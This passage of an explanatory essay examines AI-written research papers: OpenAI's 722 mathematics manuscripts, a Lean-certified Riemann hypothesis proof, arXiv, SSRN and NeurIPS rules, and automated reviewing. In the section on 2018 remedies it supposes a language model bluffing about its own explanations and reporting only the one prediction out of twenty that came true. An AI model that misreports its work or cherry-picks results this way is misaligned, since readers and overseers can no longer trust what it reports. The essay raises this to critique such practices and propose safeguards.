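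Polson's frequent co-author Vadim Sokolov rejected the word "fake". According to Li and An, he said that many of the papers grew out of earlier notes, derivations or code. He also said that their quality varied, that some might contain errors, and that the authors had not disclosed AI use consistently. The papers' subjects ranged from chess to Social Security, so even a full audit of them would provide little evidence about machine learning.

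Journals have also had more submissions. Elsevier, which owns SSRN, reported a rise of about 68% from 2021 to 2025, according to VietNamNet's *Giáo sư đại học khiến giới học thuật sốc*. That period starts before ChatGPT, so AI cannot explain all of the rise. ScienceAlert's *'AI Slop' Is Flooding Science Publishing* describes a study by the journal *Organization Science*, which found that submissions had increased while their quality fell, and concluded that current tools and incentives were producing "more rather than better research". This is more direct evidence about quality than the SSRN case, but it comes from a management journal.

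### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, claiming progress on 372 problems in mathematics and related fields. It withdrew three of them for errors within 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). That is 0.4% of the manuscripts, counting only errors that led to a withdrawal in the first day. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

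If an expert needed a week to check and understand each manuscript, the whole set would take about 14 years. Lean can shorten the checking but not the understanding. Klainerman complains that the release barely explains the central new ideas or how they build on earlier work, leaving mathematicians to work this out. He calls the release "hostile", so he is hardly neutral, but readers can check this complaint against the manuscripts.

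Klainerman also argues that a correct result can teach very little. In September, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids. He considers the flows it constructs highly unphysical and probably unstable, and thinks they reveal little about real fluids. The theorem is legitimate as an answer to the prize question, but it would be spurious in an engineering paper that cited it to support a claim about turbulence in a pipe.

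In a more extreme case, *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with the AI model Claude and written in about seventeen million lines of Lean code. Two Lean organisations then certified that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis. If this account is right, mathematicians had good grounds for accepting the theorem. Hadari and Koberda treat explaining why the argument works as a separate achievement.

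These cases give little evidence about how often AI systems produce the four patterns. In a pure mathematics paper, the theorem is usually the main claim, so it cannot be decoration for another claim, and there is no baseline to tune. The cases do show that a result can be verified without being explained, which would matter more in an applied paper where the theorem is only part of the argument.

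### What the rules now require

The preprint site arXiv announced in May 2026 that it would ban authors for a year if their paper contained clear proof, such as invented references, that they had not checked a language model's output. The ban applies to every listed author. ScienceAlert notes that arXiv has no equivalent penalty for poor evidence or illogical arguments. The rule therefore covers careless fabrication but none of the four patterns. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) also mentions a preprint cap at arXiv, a measure aimed at volume.

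SSRN's policy, *What is SSRN's Policy on the Use of Generative AI by Authors?*, requires human oversight and critical review, and says that AI should support the author's intellectual contribution without replacing it. Readers may find it hard to tell whether an author has complied. In September 2026 a journal asked either Hadari or Koberda for a brief opinion on a paper by a prominent author, and he began to suspect that AI had written all of it. The paper's disclosure that AI had helped was too vague for him to tell how much.

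Conference checklists address the four patterns more directly. The 2025 checklist for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, asks whether the claims in the abstract and introduction match the results. It also asks how the authors chose their hyperparameters, whether they report error bars, and whether each theorem comes with its full assumptions and a proof. Authors may mention goals the paper does not achieve as motivation if they make that clear, which is similar to Lipton and Steinhardt's advice on speculation.

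But the checklist has no questions about whether the baseline received equal tuning or whether the main claim depends on the theorem. Authors answer the questions themselves, and an AI system can fill in the form as easily as it writes the paper. NeurIPS asked authors to declare the use of language models only where it was an important, original or non-standard part of the method. ICLR's broader 2026 rules required authors to disclose any significant use and held them responsible for the content.

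### The 2018 remedies with machine authors

Lipton and Steinhardt want authors to ask themselves whether they would rely on their own explanation in practice. This works for people because they usually know when they are bluffing. A language model can simply answer "yes", so its explanation has to be tested. Developers could make a system record its prediction before each experiment and publish the record with the paper. For example, if the explanation of the dual-scale denoiser is right, two branches should beat a single branch of the same size. The record would have to include failed predictions, because otherwise the system could make twenty predictions and report only the one that came true.

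*The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026) argues for total opposition to AI in mathematics, but one of its proposals could be adopted without it. Journals would recognise anyone who can show an authoritative understanding of a paper as a co-owner of its ideas, even after publication. Weinreich admits that this would take immense amounts of time, since explaining a whole paper in detail often takes a graduate course, so it could work for a few important papers but not for four a day.

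Lipton and Steinhardt advise rewarding a simple idea reported with its negative results. This makes sense when those results take a lot of work, because a researcher seldom spends weeks on an idea with no chance of working. But a machine can try a hundred poor ideas and list the failures. One measure of how much readers learn from a failure is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability they had given it. If they thought the idea had an even chance of working, they learn one bit when it fails. If they were already 98% sure it would fail, they learn about 0.03 bits. Reviewers should therefore ask why anyone expected the idea to work.

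Lipton and Steinhardt hoped that retrospective surveys would strip out exaggerated claims, but these surveys are already harder to publish. A language model can summarise a hundred abstracts without judging any of them, and Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) reports that arXiv barred computer science review papers because of an "unmanageable influx". It still accepts reviews that a journal or conference has already accepted after peer review. A survey that separates sound claims from weak ones is more valuable than before, but it now has to get through an overloaded review system before arXiv will post it.

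The rule also covers position papers, one of the main forms of the critical writing that Lipton and Steinhardt wanted conferences to accept. Criticism can be mass-produced too. In *36 Preprints Withdrawn*, Bik (2026) describes an author, Edward Mason, who apparently published nothing on research integrity before 2026 and then listed 143 items on ResearchGate that year. In many of them he attacked people who investigate suspect papers, including Bik. All 36 of his preprints on SSRN were marked as withdrawn by 23 November. The numbers alone do not show that AI wrote the items, but they do show how much one critic can give the people he criticizes to read. A venue for criticism could limit this by requiring each submission to identify a specific error or report a new experiment, as Reddi and colleagues did for Adam.

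### Automated reviewing and replication

Some people expect AI to help with the problem it has created. Claudine Gartenberg, a senior editor at *Organization Science*, has seen reviewers use AI to assess papers and worries about the quality of their reviews. But she also hopes future AI tools will catch faulty data and analysis, VietNamNet reports.

Weinreich expects companies to offer automated refereeing because few people will volunteer to check thousands of machine-written papers. He compares the result to a trick in which a novice plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure of a win and a loss, or two draws, but has contributed nothing. A person who gives a machine's paper to a machine reviewer would also contribute nothing.

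Some evidence supports the optimistic view. In a randomized study at ICLR 2025, Nitya Thakkar and colleagues had a language model comment on reviewers' drafts, pointing out vague criticisms and possible misunderstandings. Of the reviewers who received comments, 27% revised their reviews. The study shows that AI can help people write clearer reviews, but not that it can recognise a spurious theorem. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study did anticipate many of the experts' objections.

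Using several automated reviewers may catch fewer extra faults than expected. If two reviewers each miss 30% of faults independently, together they miss 9%. Two copies of the same model may miss nearly the same faults, so together they could still miss close to 30%. If the same model also wrote the paper, it may have missed those faults too.

Replication is less prone to this problem, because a decorative theorem or an impressive name cannot change the result of a training run. One of Kirgis and colleagues' agents refuted its own main claim with such a run. Developers could reward AI systems for gains that remain after a separate agent re-tunes the baseline, instead of for reviewers' scores. This would encourage the systems to find out where their gains came from, though they could still explain them badly.
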